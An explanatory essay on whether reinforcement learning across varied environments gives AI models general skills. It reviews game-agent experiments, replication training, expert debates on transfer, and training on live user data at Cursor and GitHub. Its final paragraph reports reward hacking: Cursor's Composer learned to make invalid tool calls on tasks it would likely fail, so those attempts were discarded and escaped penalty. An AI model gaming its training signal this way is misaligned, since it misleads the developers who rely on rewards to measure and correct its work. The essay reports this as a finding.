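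For this to work, breadth must have been what made text prediction general, training on rewards must respond to breadth in the same way, and labs must be able to build enough of it. (In Ngo's terms, Amodei is betting on something like the easy paths hypothesis.)

The history alone doesn't show how much breadth contributed, because GPT-2 was also much larger than GPT-1 and learned from more text. Amodei's own theory of AI progress, which he dates to 2017, includes computing power, the quantity of data and the length of training as well as breadth. Breadth was probably necessary, though, because a model of any size would struggle to learn what a price list looks like from a collection of romance novels.

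It is harder to check whether the argument extends from text to rewards, which are a much sparser signal. Amodei points out that results on mathematics competitions improve steadily with the logarithm of training time, and says that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. But these results measure the kinds of task that the model practises, so they could improve in the same way even if no skills transferred to other kinds. Testing the effect of breadth requires varying the range of training environments and then trying the agent on something new. Researchers first did this at scale with games, where a program can generate as many variations as they like.

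### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple game at OpenAI called CoinRun. The agent controls a character who starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically endless. The researchers gave different agents between 100 and 16,000 levels to practise on, plus one agent that got a new level every time, and kept the amount of practice the same for all of them. They then tested each agent on levels it had never seen. They did all this with a small neural network and with a deeper one:

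| Practice levels | Small network: practice levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Deeper network: practice levels solved | Deeper network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

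After practising on 100 levels, both agents solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones, because they had largely memorised the practice levels. More levels closed the gap between practised and new levels, and so did a better network. The deeper network did slightly better on new levels after practising on 500 than the small one did after 4,000. The number of levels needed also depended on the game. In a maze game where the agent could see only the squares around it, the deeper network, with a memory added, still had a gap of about 12 percentage points after 16,000 mazes, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000.

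*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with Procgen, a set of 16 games. In almost every game, agents overfitted badly to small sets of levels, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on practised and new levels. In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain point even improved scores on the practised levels. The researchers attributed this to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which works as a curriculum.

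In another experiment, the Procgen agents played the levels in a fixed order and went back to the start whenever they failed, much as agents do in an ordinary Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making good progress, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. A lab that judged its training by scores on familiar tasks could overestimate its agents' general ability in the same way.

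These results support Amodei's analogy, since training on rewards produced broader skills when the practice was broader. But they cover only new levels of a familiar game. There was no reason to expect an agent that had mastered 100,000 levels of CoinRun to be any good at chess.

### Billions of games in one world

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) attributes the narrowness of earlier agents partly to a lack of training data, where each "data point" is a whole task. To supply more tasks and train agents that could handle new games, DeepMind built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of ramps, platforms and colored objects. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program builds each XLand task by combining a landscape, a goal for each player and the behavior of the other players.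 The goals are combinations of simple relations, such as "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow sphere" or "see the opponent". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is to stay unseen.

Each agent in the final generation practiced on 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes. It earned some reward on every test task that a person could have solved. It could also play hide and seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had kept out of its training. In one test the agent had to reach a platform with no ramp, although in training there had always been a way up. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind cautions that such behavior often looks accidental.

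The agent failed on other tasks that the researchers designed by hand. In some, there was a chasm between the agent and its target, and the agent fell in and stayed there. No training landscape had contained a place that the agent couldn't get out of.

However, the XLand agent improved greatly with a little further training. On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, it reached 39% of a generous upper limit on the score before any practice and 77% after 30 minutes. An agent trained from scratch for 30 minutes reached about 9%. If environments for language models work in a similar way, a broad collection could greatly shorten the training a model needs for each job, even if it doesn't make the model good at every job.

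DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), studied agents that learn new tasks after training has ended, with their network weights fixed. XLand now had hidden rules that the agent had to discover by experiment. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touched and leave a purple cube behind. The Adaptive Agent (AdA) could attempt each task several times and remember its earlier attempts. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did.

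This may answer Patel's puzzle about Slack. AdA could learn on the fly because it had practised doing so on a vast number of tasks, so its training environments produced the ability that was supposed to make such environments unnecessary.

The AdA researchers also tested breadth directly by training agents on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks, keeping network size the same in each comparison. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on new tasks, and the larger of the two network sizes tested gained more from it. But AdA, like its predecessor, failed where its world had a gap. Unlike people, it couldn't solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in XLand.

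So the agents became general within the range of environments their designers had built, and they tended to fail at tasks which that range covered sparsely. This suggests that the kind of variety matters more than the number of environments, since the agent would not have learned about chasms from another billion landscapes without one.

How far this applies to language models is uncertain, because the game agents began with random weights, while a language model has already learned about hazards such as holes from text. It may therefore need far fewer tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that one pass through 1,700 expert-built tasks raised a model's scores on six outside coding benchmarks.

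### Few and chosen

The main objection to Amodei's analogy is that environments are harder to supply than text. Text was already abundant, and hardly any of it was written for language models, whereas someone has to choose and pay for each environment. At the prices people quoted to Barber and Denain, a million tasks could cost as much as $2 billion, yet a million documents is a tiny amount of text for training a language model.

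Which environments are chosen may matter more than how many there are. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". A researcher at a neolab wanted tasks that resemble one another and draw on common skills. This is sensible for training, because a model that can do one task will sometimes succeed at a similar one. But it is close to the opposite of collecting tasks as broadly as possible. A founder also said that mathematics tasks, which are easy to make, transfer less well than others.

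A collection of environments could cover a hundred occupations and still be narrow in one respect, if a grader could check the result of every task. Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks without checkable results, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He told Patel that models already generalise substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and that he is almost certain this generalisation will extend to the rest, but he gave no measurements.

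Training text was also selected, but not for whether a program could grade it. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users thought worth sharing, and their choices did not exclude the kinds of work that a program can't grade.

A better reply, supported by the XLand experiments, is that some selection helps. Stooke and colleagues had the agent try each proposed task ten times and kept the task only if the agent did better than random play without already scoring highly. When they turned this filter off, the agent's scores on the tasks it handled worst fell by about 65%. AdA also learned far more from selected tasks than from random ones. But both systems selected by difficulty from an enormous range of tasks generated by a program. They are a good precedent for a lab that has such a range, but the objection is that labs don't have one.

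### Rebuilding existing software

Like Amodei, Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize expect that training across thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They think existing software can supply that variety. In their proposed method, replication training, a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The grader runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. The simplest targets are command-line tools (programs operated by typing commands), such as an obscure encryption program. Websites, professional software and games could come later.

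Programmers seldom need an exact copy of an existing program, except when a company moves one to a new system or replaces one that is too old to maintain. Barnett and colleagues argue that training models to reproduce programs still teaches skills that models lacked in 2025. To reproduce an encryption tool with 10,000 lines of code, a model has to read long instructions closely and follow them exactly, notice and recover from its earlier mistakes, and keep up the quality of its work over a project that might take a person a month. A version that only looks right will fail, because one wrong step in an encryption algorithm ruins the output. Pretraining is a precedent for using an artificial task, since almost nobody needs a model to predict the next word of an existing web page.

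Barnett and colleagues wrote this as a forecast, and researchers have since built much of the machinery. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, turned 200 open-source programs into tests for coding agents, using a procedure that could also produce training tasks. It works as follows:

1. An agent compiles the program from its source code.
2. The agent runs the program on many different inputs and turns the observed behavior into tests. It keeps adding tests to reach parts of the code that the earlier ones missed.
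3. The researchers discard any test that a dummy program can pass.
4. They remove the source code. The model under test gets only the compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the documentation.

The model can use any programming language and any design, because the tests check only behavior. The grading is also fairer than in many coding tasks, because the model can run the original program to find out what it should do.

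In May 2026 the best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs, and no model rebuilt any program completely. If a perfect copy scored 1 and anything else scored 0, training with GRPO on these tasks would have taught the models nothing. A builder can give credit for each test passed, or divide the work into smaller pieces. *ProgramDistill* (2026) describes a system that divides the work of rebuilding web applications. The agent first restores one behavior removed from a working application, then several that depend on one another, and finally rebuilds the whole application. This produced 4,063 tasks that gradually increase in difficulty, but they came from only 26 applications. If general ability depends on varied environments, the number of applications may matter more than the number of tasks.

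In *MindForge*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such practice helps with other coding work. They started with 2,235 command-line programs and prepared 1,002 of them automatically, a far better yield than the 5% or less from pull requests. A strong model then rebuilt 562 of the programs, and a 27-billion-parameter model learned to imitate its attempts. The smaller model's average share of ProgramBench tests passed rose from 38.0% to 49.5%. It also improved on all seven other coding benchmarks they tried, including gains of 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 31 points on a benchmark for translating C programs into Rust.

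This is encouraging for replication training, but it doesn't yet test the method Mechanize proposed. The model imitated a stronger one and received no rewards, so it may have learned good working habits that the stronger model would have shown on any long task. All the benchmarks were also about software. The selection problem recurred too, because Chen and colleagues had to reject programs that needed the internet, a password or special hardware. Software is abundant, but programs that run alone in a container and give the same output every time are a narrower sample of it.

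Barnett and colleagues concede that thorough tests take a lot of engineering to write. They also doubt that replication would lead to the full automation of work. It might produce systems that can complete very complex software projects from a precise design, but a brilliant coder may still be poor at management or at planning outside software. They see replication as a bridge to some later method.

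When Mechanize announced itself, it promised environments in which agents would coordinate with other people, cope with interruptions and handle long tasks without clear criteria for success. A replication task has an exact criterion and needs no coordination with anyone, so agents would have to practice those parts of a job in other environments.

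## The view that environments teach skills one at a time

Dwarkesh Patel and several others suspect that an environment mostly teaches a model the skills it practises there. If so, training on a varied sample of environments won't produce general ability, and labs will have to build environments for each skill they want to sell. Patel published this view two months before his interview with Amodei, who made the GPT-2 comparison in reply to him.

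### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asked why some people expect AGI within a few years and also welcome the growth of reinforcement learning. Labs pay a whole supply chain of companies for environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, as people do, this rehearsal is pointless. If they won't, AGI is not imminent. (Patel's test for AGI is roughly whether AI could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.)

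Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel objects that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small job. Human workers are valuable because they learn such things from experience and a few words of correction. Every job involves many such tasks, and they change from day to day.

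He makes a similar point about robots. With very little practice, people can learn to do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. But robots can't learn as people do, so companies have to go into a thousand homes to teach them to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

But teaching a common tool once can be cheaper than having the model learn it again for every user. The prices that suppliers and labs have quoted give a rough idea of when. Suppose a faithful copy of Slack costs $300,000, and a lab buys 200 tasks for it at $1,000 each and spends Mechanize's figure of $2,400 on computing for each task. The total is $980,000. If an untrained model needed an extra 100,000 tokens per session to learn Slack, at $15 per million tokens, the training would save $1.50 a session and pay for itself after about 650,000 sessions. For a program with millions of users,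 the training makes sense even if the model could have learned the program unaided. Training a model on one laboratory's own way of preparing slides would probably never pay for itself, because too few sessions would use it.

Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. So the reply answers the claim that rehearsal would be pointless, but not the claim that it can't automate a whole job.

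The dilemma also omits the possibility, illustrated by AdA in XLand, that practice in environments teaches models to learn on the job. Patel has since moved towards this view. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, he writes that training in environments is producing agents that can orient themselves in an unfamiliar problem and try something else when they get stuck, making them competent enough to start gaining real experience. He now calls it an open empirical question whether such training alone would generalise to work like building a company.

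### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel a different reason for doubt, in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. (Sutskever's company is betting on new research instead of simply scaling up current methods, so he has a stake in this too.)

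Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. A user might ask a model to fix a bug, and the model would introduce a second one. When the user pointed that out, the model would apologise and bring back the first.

Sutskever thinks the way companies choose environments may explain much of the gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance elsewhere. Pretraining didn't require this choice, because teams used all the data. Teams that build environments have many options, and they want the model to score well at release, so they look for training that would help with those tests. He suspects that they do this inadvertently. If models also generalise poorly, this training will raise their benchmark scores, but they will still disappoint on other tasks.

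A team could train on thousands of new tasks of the same type as the test without cheating. Reflection excluded training tasks that closely matched its evaluation tasks, but these new tasks could pass that kind of check.

Sutskever then compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every programming problem they can find and generate more.

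The analogy compares two different people. The second student did well after 100 hours because of a talent they already had, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor. The 10,000 hours needn't have harmed the first student, and may have made them a better programmer than they would otherwise have been. The story is therefore a good reason to distrust a high score that follows heavy drilling, but it doesn't show how much the drilling improved anything else, which is the main question in the dispute about transfer.

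Patel pointed out that a lab could respond by widening its range of environments, so that the model practises making good applications as well as winning competitions, or by looking for a method that learns more from each environment. Amodei has chosen the first approach. Sutskever favours the second, because he thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". But if companies have been choosing environments to suit benchmarks, nobody has yet properly tested the first approach.

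### One engineer, one week

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems "become good at the things they are given the chance to practice", citing how uneven their abilities are. A model that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam may still be unable to practise law and may lose at tic-tac-toe. Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed attributes this to training that rewards advice for looking good, not for helping players win.

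Reed uses Mechanize as his example of how labs fill these gaps. By his account, each environment takes one engineer a week and patches one observed failure in a leading model. He asks whether anyone expects to go on solving week-long problems "all the way into the singularity".

Mechanize's description of the job is close to this view but differs in two important ways. One engineer owns each piece of work from the idea to the finished grader, which typically takes about a week, and the company recommends starting from a specific weakness in existing models. But the result is one task, and an environment contains many tasks. Mechanize also wants each task to have several sources of difficulty. For example, the model might have to question a simulated colleague at length to track down a subtle display fault.

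The failures that Mechanize looks for are also fairly general. In one, the model settles an important design question without consulting the people it affects. In another, it ignores the conventions of the code it is adding to. Every software project has conventions, so an engineer can spend a week on one project's rules hoping the model will learn to look for the rules in any project. Building particular environments is therefore compatible with aiming at generality, as Amodei told Patel. But a company's account of its working week can't show whether the model learns the general habit.

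Reed admits that he may be mischaracterising reinforcement learning. But he thinks that if it generalised well, companies would have demonstrated this much better by now, and he complains that Amodei offered Patel only an analogy with GPT-2. His criticism of the interview is fair, but it is weaker as evidence about models, because labs have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret, and outsiders can't test for transfer without knowing what a model was trained on. The experiment by Chen and colleagues on rebuilding programs is closer to the demonstration Reed wants, though it used no rewards and covered only software tasks.

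Patel offers a better example for Reed's side. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website, yet models have improved much more slowly at using computers through the screen than at coding. Patel argues that a skill has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A thousand agents can attempt the same coding task in identical containers, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout. If coding skill carried over freely to shopping sites, this shortage of practice wouldn't matter so much. But Patel says the gap may also exist because good visual material is much scarcer in pretraining and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

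### Is progress mostly better data?

When forecasters explain AI progress, they often credit what they can to computing power and call the rest algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that a large part of the rest is really better data, meaning data closer to the tasks that companies care about and measure. (Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls the usual name a bit of a misnomer, because it covers better data as well as better algorithms.)

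Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs much better, and Millidge credits this almost entirely to larger and more closely targeted training sets. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them obsessively for one exam, and Llama 2 to a child from the jungle, who would probably be better at jungle skills that nobody tests.

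The effort now going into environments and into examples by doctors and other experts reminds Millidge of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that required writing out specialists' reasoning as rules. He concludes that AGI is somewhat further off than he had thought, because a model that needs this much help must lack "the critical core of learning". He also expects that covering every human skill this way would be inordinately expensive.

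The expense may be the weakest part of the argument. If a lab wanted 1,000 tasks for each of 1,000 occupations, and each task cost $1,000 plus $2,400 for computing, the total would be $3.4 billion. That is less than a fifth of what Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to spend on research computing in 2026, so a company could afford to teach a million skills one at a time. Patel's macrophage example raises a more serious problem, because it suggests that no list of a million tasks would cover the work.

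Millidge described his evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and proposed testing the claim about data by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same amount of computing, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel, 2026) reports a small version of this experiment. Patel and his collaborators trained models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public collections of text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

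Changing both together gave a 1.57-fold improvement a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give about 44-fold, so either the gains overlap or the separate figures are noisy.

Millidge seems to be right on the narrow question, at least for small models. A rival account, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to algorithms whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Patel acknowledges that an experiment as small as his would largely miss those gains.

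Even if gains come mostly from data, it doesn't follow that environments teach skills one at a time. The gains in Patel's experiment came from larger web scrapes and better filters, with no environments and no experts paid to write examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes between more data, better data and data that covers new skills. Patel's experiment is mainly about the first two, while Millidge's worry about experts is mainly about the third.

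One of Patel's results does favour the narrow view. As training data, the Pile, which adds medical papers, patents, court opinions and computer code to ordinary web text, did much worse than web pages linked from Reddit. Patel suggests that training on patents and the like transferred very little to multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. But the models were tiny, and he extrapolated the figure for the Pile.

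### Could automated researchers find a better way to learn?

Some people who expect AGI soon accept that environments teach skills one at a time but think it won't matter. They argue that labs need to teach only one occupation thoroughly, AI research, and that a million automated researchers could then discover how to make models learn as people do.

Patel compares this to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. People have been trying to find the algorithm for AGI for most of a century, and he finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn will find it. He adds that labs don't act as if they believe one will. An AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so if labs are teaching models that skill, they must expect the models to keep generalising poorly.

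The point about PowerPoint is weak, because labs also need income. Even a lab that was sure it would automate research in five years would need money until then, and consultants will pay for good slides now. Researchers also don't need to have an ability themselves to build it into a program; the designers of AlphaGo Zero, for example, could not play Go nearly as well as their program.

A stronger objection, from Reed, is that researchers have to try two learning methods on a varied set of real problems to choose between them, and automated researchers shut inside a data center wouldn't have such a set.

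Ryan Greenblatt, now Redwood Research's chief scientist, argued the other side in a 2026 debate that Patel published as *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Greenblatt thinks AI research suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A model can practise on small research projects that run in a container, such as training a tiny language model faster on eight chips or finding a planted bug in a training program. Separate improvements usually add up, and a researcher who wants to double the speed can see when they are halfway there, whereas in mathematics it is often hard to tell whether a proof is close.

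Patel himself gave an example that helps to answer Reed. A lab could ask a model to train a game-playing system that gets better the more it plays the same game, and reward the model for the system's improvement, which would make learning on the job a task with a score. Reed could still object that a method that learns video games quickly may not quickly learn how an office works. Patel argued similarly that OpenAI found out GPT-4.5 was disappointing by trying it, and that nobody can reproduce a year of running a business in a container. Greenblatt conceded that judgment about the largest experiments would be the hardest thing to practise, since a company gets only a few attempts at them.

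### Greenblatt's case for transfer

Greenblatt also thinks that models already transfer more than Patel allows, and would bet that a random sample of the environments used to train Anthropic's Mythos looks very different from what people do with it. Greenblatt credits transfer, along with a small amount of realistic data, for the model's ability to do that work anyway. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4 at work that is hard to check, such as writing essays, but better pretraining or direct training on human preferences could explain that improvement too.

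Patel replied that the industry has spent tens of billions of dollars turning expert judgment into environments and examples, and that this is a big part of why models became so good at coding. Greenblatt believes environments have improved since 2024 mainly because labs know better which ones to build and because AI does much of the building. On this view, removing the last couple of doublings in expert-made data would make little difference. When Patel cited the price of Google's deal with Mechanize, Greenblatt answered that labs spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel compared data to oil, which makes up a small share of the economy, though the economy would halt without it. Neither had figures for what happens when a lab works without experts.

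Their disagreement about learning on the job is clearer. Greenblatt expects that a model trained in a huge number of environments where it must work out an unfamiliar situation, with limited resources and serious consequences for mistakes, will become good at doing so anywhere. It could then join the chipmaker TSMC and learn the work there without having trained in any TSMC environments. As evidence, Greenblatt points to how models handle a large body of unfamiliar code, roughly estimating that a 2026 model understands as much after an hour as a person does after a few weeks, whereas models from around the start of 2025 matched perhaps a day of human study. But the 2026 model's understanding then levels off below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years.

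Patel doubts that such skill extends to politics or diplomacy, because a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thinks that a quick learner with time to practise and talk to people would do quite well, because most fields are fairly shallow. He adds that even if skills didn't transfer to politics, AI that was very good at research, chip design and robotics could still transform the world. Patel thought Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that automated research could greatly speed up AI progress, but still considered the amount of transfer an empirical question.

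### What each view predicts

Hardly anyone holds either view in a pure form, but the two lead to different expectations about results that researchers could obtain:

| Test | If environments teach skills one at a time | If varied practice produces general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every spreadsheet environment from training | The model becomes much worse with spreadsheets | It loses a little, and other office practice makes up most of the difference |
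| Try an occupation absent from training | Little or no gain from reinforcement learning | A clear gain, though smaller than on practised work |
| Count the tasks needed to teach each new skill | The number stays about the same from one model to the next | The number falls as training broadens |
| Write new tests unlike any known benchmark | Models that improved on the benchmarks improve much less here | Improvements carry over |
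| Leave an agent in an unfamiliar company for weeks | It soon stops improving | It goes on improving, as a new employee would |

A fair test on a new occupation compares the same pretrained model with and without reinforcement learning, because a larger or better pretrained model could do better at work it never practised without any help from environments.

In December 2025 Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. He also expected labs to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. Revenue on that scale wouldn't show which of the two views is right, since a company could earn that much by teaching a long list of skills separately. By June 2026 he thought agents might be able to work alongside someone for a full week by the end of 2027, after which the model would absorb what the agents had learned.

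Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that outperforms people at every job around 2033. If AI research is fully automated, Greenblatt would expect the second milestone within about a year. Reed expects no such rapid spread from AI research to other fields, so a long delay between the two milestones would support Reed's view.

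## The view that agents must learn from real use

Reed expects that delay because he thinks AI systems will get good at most jobs only by doing them in the real economy. If he is right, labs can't train them to that level in constructed environments alone, however many they build. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, had already made a broader case for learning from the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will come to learn mostly from the results of their actions, and that this experience will far exceed the human data used in today's systems.

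Silver and Sutton begin with the field's history, in which programs that mastered games in simulators never moved beyond these closed problems to open-ended ones. Language models then gained breadth by imitating people, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Imitation is limited because human text can't contain a theorem that nobody has proved. It also passes on mistakes. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have known no physics beyond Newton's. People got beyond each set of ideas by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think agents must do the same.

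### Long streams and real consequences

In the training described so far, each attempt starts from a fresh container and ends with a score. Silver and Sutton want agents to have a continuous stream of experience that lasts for months or years. A health assistant connected to someone's watch could follow their sleep and exercise through a winter and learn which of its suggestions had helped. Some good steps help only later or make things worse at first, and an agent scored at the end of each short session would learn to avoid them.

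They also want rewards to be grounded, meaning that they come from consequences, such as whether the people who ate a cake liked it, how a student did in an exam, or how much a company sold. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is judging it before anyone knows how the cake turns out. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, and think it limits an agent to strategies that the judge can already appreciate. By this standard, Reflection's rubrics are prejudgement, because a second model marks each report before anyone has used it. A unit test is closer to a grounded reward, since it runs the code.

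An agent that pursued a single number, such as sales, could do a lot of damage. Silver and Sutton suggest having a second neural network choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the mixture over time in response to the user's complaints. But this corrects only the faults that users notice, so an assistant whose bad advice pleased people would still be rewarded.

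The essay accepts some constructed settings, though it may sound opposed to them. Its main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton count this as experience, and they would also accept a materials simulator as a source of reward. Their best evidence therefore shows that an agent can learn a great deal from the consequences of its actions, but not that those consequences have to come from real use.

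### Can a simulation stand in for a market?

Reed defends the stronger claim by arguing that developers who don't understand a skill can't tell whether a model is getting better at it. Suppose a lab's automated researchers are trying to make the next Claude good at winning elections. They can write a test of campaigning, but the scores might rise without the model becoming better at winning votes. Reed says this already happens in coding, where maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

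The argument is strongest against a data center sealed off from the world, which is Reed's target. A lab that can hire campaign managers doesn't need to understand campaigning itself. But the managers would be judging the model's work before the result was known, and they are often wrong about what will win.

Reed also makes an argument that he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek and considers more fundamental but more speculative. In a market, whether something is good depends on what millions of people choose. Those choices don't exist until people have to make them, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't supply the data. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it worthless within about five minutes.

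The problem of predicting whether a new product will sell supports Reed's view. Simulated shoppers based on past purchases might predict the response to a slightly cheaper version of an existing breakfast cereal. But if the product is unlike anything on sale, the simulated shoppers only reflect their builder's guesses, and an agent that practises on them will learn to sell to shoppers who behave as the builder guessed.

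Whether a program compiles, however, depends on the compiler's rules and not on anyone's preferences. A container can run the same compiler that customers use, so an attempt there is as informative as one in real use.

Many questions fall between these cases. Whether a drug works, for example, is a biological fact that doesn't depend on anyone testing it, so Hayek's point doesn't apply. But no simulator can yet predict the answer reliably, so someone still has to run the trial.

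Even for new products, the argument doesn't fully support Reed's conclusion. An experienced product manager doesn't know in advance what will sell either. Much of the skill is in running small tests, reading the results and dropping bad ideas early. A builder could make thousands of simulated markets with different hidden preferences and reward an agent for discovering them through small tests, much as AdA learned to discover hidden rules in XLand. The agent would still need real customers to learn about a particular product, but perhaps not to learn how to find out what customers want. This would work only if the simulated preferences varied as real ones do. AdA failed at a situation that was almost absent from its training.

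### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of training on live use. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company turns programmers' responses to the suggestions into rewards.

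Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It could give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, then showing a suggestion earns, on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance is worth +0.15, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so in the second case the model does better to show nothing. (The reward that Cursor really uses also takes account of the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to others.)

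The training method requires suggestions from the same version of the model that it is updating. Each update makes the old data stale, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can update the model again. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

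In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes larger edits:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's systems collect billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
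3. The company updates the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on its own test suites to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor then ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. Edits by the improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%.

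These are modest gains for a model that had already learned mainly in simulated coding environments, which Jackson and colleagues say have worked very well. They turned to live use because a computer is much easier to simulate than its user. They don't report what the same effort would have achieved with better simulations, so their results show that live use can improve an agent, but not that it is necessary.

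Other developers have built similar systems. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* explains how to connect a reinforcement learning framework to a live code-completion service, so that the framework uses requests, suggestions and accept-or-reject decisions to produce updated weights.

### What to reward and what to discard

GitHub originally optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, but a programmer who accepts a suggestion has only glanced at it. GitHub realized that this target could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to its article *The road to better completions*, so it now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. GitHub does not describe this as live reinforcement learning, but anyone who trains on live use faces the same choice between measures. In Silver and Sutton's terms,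 accepting a suggestion is close to prejudgement, while keeping it is closer to a consequence. Neither is a complete measure of quality, since code with a security hole can stay in a project for years.

Deciding which interactions to leave out also requires care. Cursor at first discarded examples where Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to open a file. Discarded examples couldn't earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

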